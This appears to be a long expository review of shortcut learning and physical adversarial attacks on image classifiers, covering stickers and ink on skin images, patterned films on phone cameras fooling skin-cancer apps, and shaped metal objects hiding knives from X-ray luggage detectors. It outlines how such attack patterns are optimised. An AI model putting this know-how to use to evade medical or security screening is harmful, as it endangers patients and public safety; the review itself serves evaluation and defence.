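The ISIC archive, from which Finlayson and colleagues took their skin images, pools photographs from many research groups, and some groups left objects such as coloured stickers in the picture. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, by Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, is based on 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from the archive. Coloured stickers appear in 8,973 of the benign images and none of the malignant ones.

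Nauta and colleagues call the stickers colour calibration charts. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) trace them to a study of moles in children, in which the researchers placed large coloured stickers next to healthy moles. Melanoma is rare in children, so such a study would supply thousands of images with stickers, almost none of them showing cancer.

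A network trained on these images can easily learn the coincidence. Any adjustment that lowers the malignant score when a block of bright colour is present reduces the loss on thousands of benign images without raising it on the malignant ones. Gradient descent makes that adjustment just as it would for a real sign that a lesion is harmless, so the network learns to use the sticker as a shortcut.

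Nauta and colleagues trained VGG16 and counted an image as malignant if the network's predicted probability of malignancy was at least 0.4. The network correctly classified 75.0% of all benign images in the test set, but the rate was 99.9% for those with a sticker and only 53.7% for those without one.

They then removed the stickers by inpainting, in which a second network fills a hole in an image with plausible content, in this case skin. The share of moles recognised fell from 99.9% to 78.8%, so the stickers explain about 21 points of the difference between the two groups. The moles photographed with stickers also seem to have been easier to recognise even without them, as the researchers suspected, which would explain the other 25 points. That would make sense if they were children's moles.

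Nauta and colleagues also tested the more dangerous error, in which a sticker makes the network miss a cancer. They cut stickers out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones, then discarded any image in which the sticker overlapped the lesion, leaving 361. The network recognised 88.6% of these cancers without the stickers and 19.1% with them, and its prediction changed from malignant to benign for 69.5% of the images. The paper describes the 69.5% as a share of the cancers that the network had first recognised, but the arithmetic only works if it is a share of all 361. The network missed about 78% of the cancers it had first recognised.

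Unlike Finlayson and colleagues, the team could check whether the sticker had simply hidden something important. They inpainted the area it would have covered in the original malignant images. This did not produce the large drops, so the sticker itself had caused them.

### Training without the stickers

Nauta and colleagues inpainted every sticker in the training images and trained the same architecture again. The new network no longer needed stickers to recognise benign moles. It recognised 99.9% of the benign images with stickers and 99.3% of the same images with the stickers removed. But pasting a sticker beside a cancer still cut the share of cancers it recognised from 83.9% to 51.2%, and its prediction changed for a third of the malignant images. This suggests that a shortcut learned from stickers in the training images was not the only problem.

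That network had not trained on images with stickers, so it could not have learned to associate them with a diagnosis. The researchers suggest that the stickers made its output unreliable because they were unfamiliar. Yet their effect was fairly consistent, as the predicted probability of malignancy fell in 93.4% of the images.

Penzel and Denzler ran a similar comparison on four architectures and got a clearer result. They trained each one twice to tell moles from melanomas, once with stickers in half of the mole images and once with no stickers. They faded stickers into ten melanoma images, five different stickers per image, and measured how much the network's output changed per step. The table gives the average change in percentage points. The last column is for networks with their original ImageNet weights and no training on skin images.

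| Architecture | Trained with stickers | Trained without stickers | ImageNet weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.52 | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

When networks were trained with stickers, the sticker changed the average prediction from melanoma to harmless in the first three architectures, all convolutional. The average prediction of the vision transformer, ViT-B/16, also shifted toward harmless but did not cross the threshold. The sticker barely changed the predictions of networks trained without stickers.

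One likely reason Nauta and colleagues' retrained network still failed on a third of the cancers is that they froze most of VGG16, training only its final layers and leaving the feature-extracting layers with their ImageNet weights. Penzel and Denzler found that ImageNet weights are usually more sensitive to stickers than weights trained on sticker-free skin, and suspect this is because telling colours apart is useful for everyday photographs. The frozen layers would keep that sensitivity. The choice of images may also matter. Penzel and Denzler used only ten melanomas, all of which the networks had classified correctly beforehand, while Nauta and colleagues' 361 cancers were more likely to include borderline cases, which a small change can cause a network to misclassify.

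In Penzel and Denzler's tests, the networks trained with stickers were 2 to 4 points less accurate than the others on images without stickers. On images that included stickers, they were more accurate in all four architectures. A developer who drew the test set from the same archive as the training images would therefore have wrongly chosen a network trained with stickers, and might not have noticed the problem.

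*Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features* (Reimers, 2021) provides further, though less direct, evidence. It tested statistically whether a network's output still depends on a feature after accounting for the true diagnosis. The networks depended on the stickers and on the patient's age and skin colour. They also depended on the asymmetry and border of the lesion, which dermatologists do use, so a network can use shortcuts alongside real medical evidence.

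Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, describe earlier experiments in which networks scored surprisingly well after training on images with a black box over the lesion. The rest of the image evidently contains a good deal of information about the diagnosis. But these networks had to use the surroundings, and a network trained with the lesion visible may rely on them much less.

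### Surgical ink

Stickers made a network classify cancers as harmless, whereas ink can cause false positives. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious lesion before they cut it out, so ink is more common in pictures of such lesions.

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a network on 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas). They used three versions of each image: without ink, with ink, and cropped to remove the ink.

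| Version | Melanomas recognised | Benign moles recognised | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The network raised false alarms on 17 of the 107 benign moles without ink and on 58 with it. With ink, it also detected the one melanoma it had missed before. The AUROC fell only slightly, so the network still ranked most melanomas above most moles. The ink had mainly raised all the scores, so more benign moles passed the fixed threshold. A higher threshold would have undone much of the damage on inked images, but it couldn't have done so for Finlayson and colleagues' patched chest X-rays. In a clinic, though, only some moles have ink around them, and one threshold can't suit both inked and unmarked moles.

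Cropping the images worked better than leaving the skin clean. Other things around the lesion may also have misled the network, or cropping may have helped only because the lesion filled more of the picture.

By 2026, researchers were looking for the same weakness in large multimodal models, which take in text and images and answer in words. In earlier tests, adding labelled example images to the prompt had made commercial models better at judging lesions on darker skin and worse on lighter skin. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small model whose internals they could examine because it is open.

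Their method first uses a separate model to score how well each of up to 20,000 words fits each photograph. For each word, a linear regression then finds the direction in OpenFlamingo's internal activity that best matches that word's scores. Finally, the gradient shows how fast the answer "malignant" becomes more probable as the activity moves in that direction.

Two of the highest-ranking terms were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin). When Janizek and colleagues looked at the photographs that best matched these terms, they found blue and purple pen marks. The terms ranked highly for darker skin whether or not the prompt included examples, but for lighter skin only when it had none.

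To test this, Janizek and colleagues generated pictures of light and dark skin without lesions and added purple dots with software. The dots raised the probability of "malignant" in exactly the three situations identified by the ranking. A model's reliance on a shortcut can therefore change with the wording and examples in a prompt, without retraining. They suggest that ink may appear more often on some skin types than on others in the example images.

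However, the model may have mistaken the purple dots for a lesion, because the prompt implies that every picture shows one and these pictures had none. Dots in another colour would have helped to rule this out. The researchers also measured a change in the probability of a word, which doesn't tell us how many diagnoses would change, and they tested the dots on only this one small model. Adding dots requires no access to a model's internals, so a version of the same test could be run on the commercial models that prompted the study.

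### Why a mark nobody computed can work

The toy classifier from the first section helps show why these results are surprising. A computed pattern of about 2,007 pixels moved its score by about 1,004w, where w is the size of each weight. An ordinary mark of the same size raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, because the weights have random signs. If each pixel changes by 0.5, the typical total is 0.5 × √2,007 × w, or about 22w. An ordinary mark should therefore move the score about 45 times less than a computed one.

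Training can close that gap if a certain sticker always accompanies one diagnosis, because it shifts the weights until the sticker's pixels push the output in the same direction. This fits the network to the pattern, the reverse of what an attacker does when computing a patch. Plain marks also have more effect on real networks than on the toy model, because real filters respond to edges and blocks of colour, so the effects of neighbouring pixels cancel less completely than they would with random signs.

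A small local change may overturn a diagnosis because the network has learned a shortcut. It may also do so because any network, whatever its training data contained, has directions in which its output changes very easily, and optimisation finds them. The two explanations predict different results in several tests.

| Test | Learned shortcut | Optimised direction |
|---|---|---|
| Train the network again without the mark | the mark stops working | a newly computed pattern still works |
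| Pair the mark with the other diagnosis in training | the mark pushes the other way | little change |
| Aim for a different diagnosis | the mark can't do it | the attacker computes another pattern |
| Shuffle the pixels inside the mark | a plain coloured mark still works | the pattern loses most of its effect |

The evidence favours the explanation that networks learned to use ISIC stickers as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Removing stickers from the training data cut their effect by about half in Nauta and colleagues' network and by nearly nine-tenths or more in Penzel and Denzler's four networks. Stickers and ink are both coloured marks on skin, yet stickers lowered the malignant score and ink raised it, each towards the diagnosis it tends to accompany in the archives. This pattern also supports a shortcut, since a general sensitivity to foreign objects would not by itself explain it. However,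 the comparison is across different networks, and nobody has shown how often ink and melanoma occurred together in the training data for Winkler and colleagues' network.

In a controlled experiment, *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) added an artificial mark, a picture of a microscope lens, to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in an ISIC dataset and trained a separate VGG-16 network on each version. It estimated how much of the variation inside each network the lens accounted for, compared with eight other artefacts and nine diagnoses. At the final output, the lens's share rose from about 0% to 43% as the lens became more common among the melanoma images.

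The network that had never trained on the lens registered it in its early layers, but by the last two layers the lens accounted for less than 1% of the variation. This was true even when Rane and colleagues tested the network on images in which the lens and melanoma nearly always appeared together. A network can evidently detect a foreign object and then discard that information. Stickers did affect Nauta and colleagues' retrained network, which had the same basic architecture, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps the frozen layers or the stickers' bright colours. The two teams also measured different things, and an object that accounts for little of the variation across a whole dataset could still change the labels of some images.

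The patches of Finlayson and colleagues are harder to explain by shortcuts, because they could push a classifier towards either diagnosis and did much more damage than control patches cut from real medical images. But both explanations can be true of the same patch. If a network relies on stickers, optimising a patch to raise its "benign" score may well produce something that resembles a sticker. A direct test would be to compute patches on a network trained on images with stickers, then try them on an otherwise identical network trained on images without stickers. If the patches lost most of their effect, much of that effect must have come from the shortcut.

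It is unclear whether the red pen dots of Kügler and colleagues affected the networks because they resembled something in the training images or because they were unfamiliar. Two averages are not enough to distinguish these explanations. It would help to know whether the dots pushed most of the 25 networks towards the same diagnosis. A shortcut learned from shared training data should have that effect, while unfamiliar marks would more likely produce varied diagnoses.

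### Whether a deliberate mark is an adversarial patch

Suppose someone who knows about the ISIC stickers puts one next to a melanoma so that it will be overlooked. The picture is an adversarial example, because the alteration is deliberate. Whether the sticker is an adversarial patch depends on the definition. *Do Adaptive Active Attacks Pose Greater Risk Than Static Attacks* (Drenkow, 2023) describes patch attacks as changes that are confined to one area, meant to work on many images, and possible to carry out physically. The sticker meets all three conditions, but it is not a patch under the narrower definition used here, which requires optimisation.

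A good argument for the broader definition is that a rule covering only computed patterns would miss an attack that harms the patient in the same way and requires less skill. To compute a patch, an attacker needs a copy of the target network or a reasonable substitute, whereas anyone who browses a public archive may be able to see a shortcut.

Still, the narrower definition is more useful for reading the evidence. A shortcut pushes towards one diagnosis, and only in networks that have learned it, so a developer can remove much of the danger by cleaning the training data. That would do little against a pattern computed afterwards for the cleaned network. Test results for one also can't be applied to the other. Stickers flipped the diagnosis for 69.5% of cancers in Nauta and colleagues' test, but that network had been trained on images with stickers, so the result is little help in predicting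 how well a computed patch would work.

Intent is a poor way to distinguish adversarial patches from other marks, because it can't be seen in the image. A researcher's sticker beside a child's mole can be identical to an attacker's sticker beside a melanoma, and a network will respond to both in the same way.

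## Transparent stickers on a phone camera

A patterned film on a phone's camera affects every picture the camera takes, whereas a pen mark or sticker on the skin affects only pictures of that lesion. Junsei Oda and Kazuhiro Takemoto of the Kyushu Institute of Technology tested such films on three phone apps that check for skin cancer and published the results in *Scientific Reports* in May 2025. The apps got 60% to 85% of melanoma images wrong with a film on the lens, compared with 15% to 60% without one. The film probably made at least two of the apps less accurate, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of having printed plastic in front of the lens.

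### How a dot on the lens changes the picture

The idea comes from *Adversarial camera stickers*, by Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019). They wanted a classifier to mislabel every object of a chosen kind without touching the objects, so they printed small coloured dots on transparent film and stuck it over the lens.

A dot on the glass appears in the picture as a wide, blurry, see-through spot, because the camera focuses on the scene and the dot is much too close to be sharp. Light from any one point of the scene enters across the width of the lens, which bends it back together at one point on the sensor. The dot blocks only some of that light, so it dims or tints many points of the scene a little instead of hiding one completely. Li and colleagues found that below a certain size, printing a smaller dot made the spot fainter but no narrower.

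They described the effect on each pixel with a blending formula:

x′ = (1 − α)·x + α·γ

Here x is the original value of the pixel, γ is the dot's colour and α is its opacity, which is highest at the dot's centre and fades to zero around it. The patch formula has the same form, but its mask m is 1 inside the patch, while α stays well below 1. Suppose a black dot has an opacity of 0.2 over both a mole of brightness 0.3 and the surrounding skin of brightness 0.8. The mole darkens to 0.24 and the skin to 0.64. The mole is still visible, but the difference in brightness has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.4.

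A sticker beside a mole takes up only a small part of the picture. A film on the lens is just as small physically, but its spots can spread over much of the picture, including the lesion, and they stay in the same places wherever the camera points. A camera sticker is therefore not an adversarial patch as defined here, since it isn't confined to a small region of the image and can't freely set the pixels it covers. It also differs from a faint full-image perturbation, which can brighten one pixel and darken the next, because a blurry spot has to change neighbouring pixels together.

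This restriction is severe for the toy classifier from the first section. Changing every pixel by 0.02 in the most damaging direction moved its score by about 1,004w. Spots that darken half the picture by 0.1 would typically move the score by only about 11w, even though each affected pixel changes five times as much, because most of the effects cancel. The effect on a real network is likely to be larger, as with plain marks on the skin.

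### Choosing positions and colours

The optics fix most properties of a spot. Li and colleagues photographed the same scene with and without a printed dot and adjusted the formula until it reproduced the difference. This gave them the width, opacity and softness of spots they could physically make. They also drew up a list of ten colours. The attacker could then choose only the position and colour of each dot.

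Because the film stays the same from one picture to the next, a single pattern has to work on all pictures of the chosen object. For a set of training photographs with the correct label y, the search looks for the dots that maximise

Σ [ L(θ, x′, y) − L(θ, x′, ŷ) ]

where L is the loss function and ŷ is the label the attacker wants. The first term grows as the network loses confidence in the correct label, and the second rewards confidence in the wrong one. The program tries a dot at every position on a grid, in every colour, and keeps the most damaging combination. It does the same for the other dots, repeats the whole round until the total stops rising, and then uses the gradient to fine-tune the positions.

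Li and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 whose internals they could see. Adding the dots to the image files of keyboard photographs cut the model's accuracy on them from 85% to 48% and raised the share it labelled "computer mouse" from 0% to 36%. The attack was much stronger when the search could ignore physical limits and pick any colour, size and opacity. One such pattern made the model label 83% of street signs "projector". With printable dots, the model gave street signs the chosen label in only 33% of cases, averaged over 50 labels.

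The team then filmed real objects through printed films, in five videos of 1,000 frames each. The network gave the chosen wrong label in 43% to 61% of frames and the correct one in 19% to 33%. Frames from one video look alike, so this is closer to five tests than to 5,000, and the results include no matching videos without a film. The specific labels partly make up for that. Dust or blur might stop a network from recognising a street sign, but with 1,000 labels to choose from it would hardly ever lead to "guitar pick". (The video in which a keyboard became a "space bar" is less convincing.)

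A skin app that answers only "suspicious" or "harmless" offers no such check, because it can make only one error on any given picture, and anything that disturbs the picture can produce it. Even a plain film with no computed pattern may be enough. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) put a plain cyan film over the front camera of a Tesla, and the car's display showed a red traffic light as green. With a plain red film, the car failed to detect a stop sign.

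Zolfi and colleagues also optimised films against object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture. With a real camera pointed at a screen, their film lowered the detector's average precision for stop signs by about 42%. Average precision reflects both missed and false detections, so this figure is not the share of signs the detector missed, although the paper's abstract describes it that way.

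### From surrogate networks to commercial apps

An attack on a commercial app is usually a black-box attack. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) had already described a black-box attack on object detectors through the lens, using a translucent patch with adjustable position, colour, width and transparency. Oda and Takemoto relied on transfer from surrogate networks. Takemoto had earlier studied universal patterns with Hirano and Minagi in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, which tested them on three diagnostic tasks, including skin cancer.

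For the new study, Oda and Takemoto trained eleven surrogates on a public collection of about 10,000 skin lesion images. They first added the dots to image files. Random dot patterns produced error rates between 15.3% and 25.4%. Patterns computed on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, produced an average error rate of 83.5% on the other networks, roughly 58 to 68 percentage points higher than the random arrangements.

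That is strong transfer, though the conditions favoured it. All the surrogates were trained on the same collection, and Bortsova and colleagues found that full-image attacks transfer better between models trained on the same patients. A commercial app may have quite different training images and architecture.

In the physical stage, Oda and Takemoto attached printed films to the phone's camera and photographed lesion images on a monitor. The table gives the results for melanoma images with the ResNet-18 pattern. The last two columns show how many images changed in each direction, inferred from the percentages.

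| App | Melanoma images | Wrong without film | Wrong with film | Right before, wrong with film | Wrong before, right with film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermoApp | 100 | 33% | 83% | 51 of 67 (76.1%) | 1 of 33 |
| SkiniveMD | 20 | 60% | 85% | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 2 of 12 |
| Blemish Types | 20 | 15% | 60% | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 0 of 3 |

The trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive, in *Skin cancer detection apps shown vulnerable to camera sticker hacks, study finds*, reported attack success rates of 50% to 80% for melanoma images but left out the apps' error rates without the sticker. SkiniveMD already missed 60% of melanomas in this test, and the sticker added 25 percentage points. It added 50 points for DermoApp and 45 for Blemish Types. Without the original error rates, readers could easily conclude that a sticker makes a working app miss most melanomas.

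Kimhi and colleagues calculated rates among images that an app first classified correctly. By that measure, the rates for the ResNet-18 pattern run from 53% to 88%, so the headline range is a loose summary of them. But the highest rate, 87.5%, is for the app that performed worst without a film, and it is based on just eight images.

### Why harmless moles were less affected

Results for pictures of benign moles changed much less than results for pictures of melanomas. One likely reason is that the same film tends to push every picture towards the same answer. If that answer is "harmless", the push turns correctly recognised melanomas into errors but leaves correctly recognised moles correct. In an app with only two answers, a push towards one of them cannot increase both kinds of error.

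The same can happen in an app that names more conditions. A mole mistaken for a dermatofibroma, another benign growth, is still classed as harmless if the researchers score only whether the app recognised the risk, but an app that mistakes a melanoma for a dermatofibroma has missed a cancer.

The gap between melanomas and moles could come from a successful adversarial pattern or from a simple loss of image quality. Doctors recognise melanomas partly by irregular borders and uneven colour, which a hazy film or a few blurry spots could make harder to see. A plain mole has fewer such signs to obscure.

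The pattern tested here mostly caused missed cancers, but a different film might cause false alarms. Li and colleagues could choose the label that their dots produced, so a pattern computed to push towards "melanoma" might have affected the moles more. A patient with a harmless mole would then face needless worry and perhaps a biopsy.

### How well the experiment supports the headline

The physical results don't include a blank film or one with randomly placed dots, which is the biggest gap in the design. The random patterns in the digital stage controlled for the presence of dots, but a real film can also reflect light, soften the focus and shift the colours. The Tesla demonstration gives a concrete reason to worry about these effects, though its films put a strong colour over the whole lens, while Oda and Takemoto's were nearly clear.

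The computed patterns did much better than random ones in image files, so the arrangement of the dots probably contributed to the errors in the apps too. But the 50–80% success rate is for the film as a whole, and the pattern's share of it is unknown. If a blank film had raised DermoApp's error rate from 33% to 60%, for example, the pattern would account for only 23 of the 50 added percentage points.

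With DermoApp, 51 images went from right to wrong and only one went the other way, a split far too lopsided to be chance. Sample size matters more for Blemish Types and SkiniveMD, where only nine images changed in each. In Blemish Types all nine got worse, which would happen by luck in fewer than one in 100 such tests. In SkiniveMD seven got worse and two got better. If the film had no effect, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would turn up about 18% of the time.

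The true success rates are also uncertain. Among images first classified correctly, the 95% confidence intervals are about 65% to 85% for DermoApp, 53% to 98% for SkiniveMD and 31% to 74% for Blemish Types, so the true rate could be below the low end of the headline range. These intervals account only for chance in the choice of images, and can't show whether the pattern or the plastic caused the errors.

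For two of the apps, Oda and Takemoto gave each image up to three trials and counted it as wrong if any answer was wrong. This makes an attack look more reliable than it would be in a single photograph. If the three answers were independent, a 52.9% chance of at least one error would mean a 22% chance per photograph, and 87.5% would mean 50%. Repeated photographs of the same screen will usually get similar answers, so the overstatement is probably smaller.

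The effect on the comparison depends on how the pictures without a film were scored. If they also had three chances to go wrong, the comparison is fair, although both error rates are too high for a single photograph. If they had only one chance, the extra trials would create a difference even if the film did nothing. If the three answers were independent, an app that is wrong on 15% of single pictures would be wrong at least once in three tries on 39% of images. A baseline of 33% would become 70%, and one of 60% would become 94%, which is more than the 85% SkiniveMD reached with the film. The answers are unlikely to be fully independent, so these figures show the most that the extra trials could add. The one-sided changes in the table would also be less impressive under this scoring rule, since an image with the film would count as right only if all three answers were right.

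The study's rule also fits poorly with how people might use an app. Someone who photographs a melanoma three times and gets two warnings and one "harmless" result may well see a doctor, but under the rule that image would count as a successful attack.

All the pictures were taken of a monitor rather than a patient. A monitor lets researchers present the same confirmed melanomas under the same conditions, which few could do with living patients. But it also gives off light, limits the colours and adds a pixel grid that can interfere with the camera's. These effects may have caused some of the errors made without a film, and SkiniveMD's 60% in particular may be a poor guide to its performance on skin.

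Using a monitor could have made the attack look either stronger or weaker. If an app already has trouble classifying a picture of a screen, a small disturbance might be enough to change its answer, which would make the film look too effective. But a film might scatter the light of a bright screen differently from light reflected off skin, and the pattern would then be less well matched to the test. In ordinary use, the distance, lighting and angle also vary. Li and colleagues' stickers kept working on real objects from several angles, so these changes would not necessarily stop a film from working. However, they controlled the network as well as the camera, and a pattern that has to transfer to an unknown app may tolerate less variation.

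### Replies and later tests

The makers of the three apps don't seem to have replied publicly to the sticker study, and Managed Healthcare Executive's report contains no response from them. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a blank film, on real skin or on newer versions of the apps.

Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025), in *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, tested three ways of attacking skin classifiers without access to their internals and found that all three reliably made the classifiers worse. They attacked the networks directly and didn't test films on a phone, so their results support the general claim that skin classifiers are vulnerable to attack but don't answer the questions about the film.

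Research on lens attacks has continued mainly with cars. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that small scratches on a lens or its cover produced streaks under bright lights, causing software to estimate that other vehicles were up to 32% closer or 36% farther away than they were. He and colleagues see scratches as harder to notice than stickers, since a printed sticker marks every picture and a routine inspection would find it. That is a good objection for cars, where a film on the camera has no obvious purpose, but many people put clear protective films on their phone cameras, as Oda and Takemoto point out, and a phone's owner may not examine one closely. Attaching a film takes no skill, though computing a pattern that works does.

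A separate study in December 2026 showed that such apps can be unreliable even without an attacker. HealthDay's *Mobile Apps Rarely Meet Thresholds for Identifying Skin Lesions* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Zhang and colleagues tested ten apps on 193 lesions with diagnoses confirmed under the microscope. Individual apps recognised anywhere from 0% to 100% of the melanomas. The two apps that found every melanoma recognised only about 14% of harmless lesions as harmless.

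If an app already missed every melanoma, a film on the camera would have no correct melanoma results to change. An app that labels nearly everything suspicious might resist a film designed to make lesions look harmless and still be of little use.

Blemish Types was among the ten apps, according to Berliner Zeitung's *App statt Arzt?*, which cites the Washington Post. Zhang and colleagues loaded finished photographs into the apps, so they didn't test the phone's camera or a monitor in front of it. In response to questions about accuracy, not stickers, the makers of Blemish Types and two other apps told the Post that their products aren't meant to diagnose skin cancer. Only ten of the 16 apps the researchers originally found were still available by April 2026. Because these products change so quickly, Oda and Takemoto's figures may already describe versions that few people use.

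## Objects in an X-ray and edits to a CT scan

Stickers on the skin and films on a lens change the light that reaches a camera, but an X-ray machine measures how much of its beam gets through the patient, so a printed pattern would barely show in the image. An attacker would need a solid object that blocks X-rays, which can only weaken the beam. Researchers have used specially shaped pieces of metal to fool systems that detect knives in luggage, but nobody seems to have published a similar test on a patient or a phantom (a dummy used in place of a patient). Someone who edits the file after the scan doesn't face these limits. In a 2019 experiment, edited CT scans misled both radiologists and software.

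### What an X-ray picture records

A narrow beam of X-rays weakens exponentially as it passes through a material. Hubbell and Seltzer (1995), in *Tables of X-Ray Mass Attenuation Coefficients and Mass Energy-Absorption Coefficients*, give the law, which can be written as

I = I₀ · exp(−μt)

Here I₀ is the strength of the beam before it enters the material, I is its strength after it leaves, and t is the material's thickness. The attenuation coefficient, μ, depends on the material and on the energy of the rays. The law assumes rays of a single energy and ignores scattered rays, so it is only approximate for a hospital machine.

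A sheet of aluminium one millimetre thick lets through 93% of an X-ray beam at 60 keV (thousand electronvolts), an energy within the range that hospitals use. The National Bureau of Standards' *X-ray Attenuation Coefficients From 10 kev to 100 Mev* (1959) lists a coefficient of 0.268 square centimetres per gram for aluminium at this energy, and the Particle Data Group's *Muons in aluminum (Al)* gives a density of 2.699 grams per cubic centimetre. Multiplying the two gives a μ of 0.72 per centimetre, so the fraction transmitted is exp(−0.072). An error of 5% in the coefficient would change the result by less than half a percentage point.

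The same calculation for other materials shows how widely they differ.

| Material | μ at 60 keV, per cm | Share of the beam that passes 1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.20 | 98% |
| Aluminium | 0.72 | 93% |
| Iron | 9.3 | 39% |
| Lead | 58 | 0.3% |

Soft tissue absorbs X-rays roughly as much as water does. If ink does too, a layer a hundredth of a millimetre thick removes about 0.02% of the beam, whatever the ink's colour, so the toaster sticker would be close to invisible on a chest X-ray. A pigment containing a heavy metal would block more, by an amount that depends on the metal.

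An object that shows up on an X-ray multiplies the signal by the fraction of the beam it lets through. If one part of the chest lets through 10% of the beam and a neighbouring part 14%, adding the aluminium sheet reduces these to 9.3% and 13%. Both fall by the same proportion, so the anatomy stays visible through the metal. The effect is the same whether the sheet is in front of the patient or behind. A digital patch, by contrast, replaces the pixels it covers.

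### A change in one direction only

Because exp(−μt) is never greater than 1, no object can strengthen the beam. Radiologists usually view X-rays with bone in white and air in black, so an object can only make its part of the picture whiter. It could imitate a dense spot in the lung, but it could not add the black band of air that marks a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) or make a white tumour look like dark, healthy lung. Thick metal could still hide a real pneumothorax or tumour.

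This limit applies to the signal at each point, not to contrast. A metal plate with a hole in it leaves the area under the hole darker than its surroundings, and software that rescales the brightness of the whole image might then make that area darker than it would be without the plate. The limit also doesn't determine which diagnosis an object favours, because extra white could raise or lower a network's score for a disease, depending on what the network has learned.

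Still, an attack is considerably harder when it can only brighten pixels. Suppose the picture shows a hundredfold range of signal on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. A millimetre of aluminium then brightens each pixel by about 0.016, and a millimetre of iron by about 0.20. In the toy classifier from the first section, brightening helps the attacker at only half the pixels, so the attacker would put metal over those and leave gaps over the rest. To match a full-image perturbation of 0.02, the iron pattern, gaps included, would have to extend over about 20% of the picture, whereas an ordinary patch needed 4%. The aluminium pattern would achieve only about 39% of the effect even if it covered the whole picture. Real metalwork could not follow individual pixels this closely, so a real attack would be weaker than these figures suggest.

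### Metal objects in luggage

The closest physical demonstration comes from airport-style security. In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) designed small metal objects that made a network fail to recognise a knife packed in the same bag. Because colour and texture disappear in an X-ray, the team optimised the objects' shape and position in the bag.

To compute a shape, the team needed to know how a change in thickness would change the picture. Manufacturers keep their scanners' image processing secret, so the team scanned pieces of iron, aluminium and plastic of known thickness and fitted an exponential curve for each material. They could then multiply a simulated object into an existing X-ray. Because the simulation is ordinary arithmetic, they could compute the gradient of the network's error with respect to the object's surface, much as Brown and colleagues did with the pixels of their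 sticker. The program moved points on the surface to increase the error, with a penalty for moving neighbouring points very differently, which kept the shapes printable. A second network learned by trial and error where to put the objects.

Liu and colleagues measured mean average precision, the mean of the average precision for each type of item. They simulated attacks on four detectors, using a public collection of X-rays of knives and other cutting tools. The attacks used objects that took up about 2% of the image and lowered the detectors' scores from 65–74% to 19–23%.

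The score for one of the detectors, DOAM, fell from 74.0% to 23.1%. Plain metal spheres lowered it only to 67.8%, so ordinary clutter doesn't explain the result. But much of the effect came from the choice of position. DOAM still scored 51.6% when the optimised shapes were at fixed positions.

Next, the team printed 16 objects in iron, packed them with everyday items and collected 80 X-rays from a commercial scanner of a type common in stations and airports. They had computed the objects on DOAM, and then tested them on three detectors newly trained on images from that scanner. The table gives the mean average precision.

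| Detector | No adversarial object | Object in the best position found | Object slightly shifted and turned | Object placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91.4% | 33.2% | 51.0% | 76.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.4% | 24.7% | 57.4% | 75.6% |
| LIM | 96.2% | 29.5% | 51.4% | 77.3% |

The attack transferred to networks with a different design, but it depended on position. A small shift or rotation reduced the damage by about 30% to 46%, and random placement reduced it by around 70%.

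The scanner was commercial, but the researchers trained the detection networks themselves because the manufacturer's detection software was a trade secret. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes an attack on a commercial inspection system, and it is unknown how the manufacturer's software would have responded. The physical test also has no control with plain pieces of iron. The simulations suggest that plain metal would have caused a much smaller drop, but some of the drop may come from having more metal near the knife.

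Liu and colleagues also released a dataset of 5,587 X-rays. Of these, 4,537 are for training and contain no adversarial objects. The other 1,050 show 210 arrangements of items, each scanned five times, with zero to four adversarial objects. DOAM scored 91.7% with no adversarial objects, and its score fell to 73.0%, 50.1%, 30.8% and 27.5% with one, two, three and four. The 27.5% is an average across items whose scores differed widely, including 53.6% for scissors and 6.0% for utility knives.

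The attack had little effect on large items. In simulations on a second public collection, DOAM's score for laptops fell from 97.1% to 95.5%. Liu and colleagues think this is because a laptop fills so much of the picture that the network still has plenty of other evidence. By the same logic, a small lung nodule might be easier to attack than an enlarged heart, but the analogy is untested.

### From a suitcase to a patient

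Liu and colleagues mention hospital health examinations as a possible use for their method but tested it only on luggage. The physics would be the same in a hospital, and the basic method would still be to fit a curve to a scanner and use that curve to optimise a shape, but several other things would change.

Luggage scanners add colour according to the material, showing metals in blue and organic substances in orange. In the attack, simulated objects coloured like iron cut DOAM's score to 23.1%, while those coloured like aluminium or plastic cut it only to about 55%. The researchers attribute this to knives also being metal, which makes a metal object resemble the detector's targets. An ordinary chest X-ray has no such colours, so a millimetre of iron and about 13 millimetres of aluminium would look equally white at 60 keV, and neither would look much like pneumonia.

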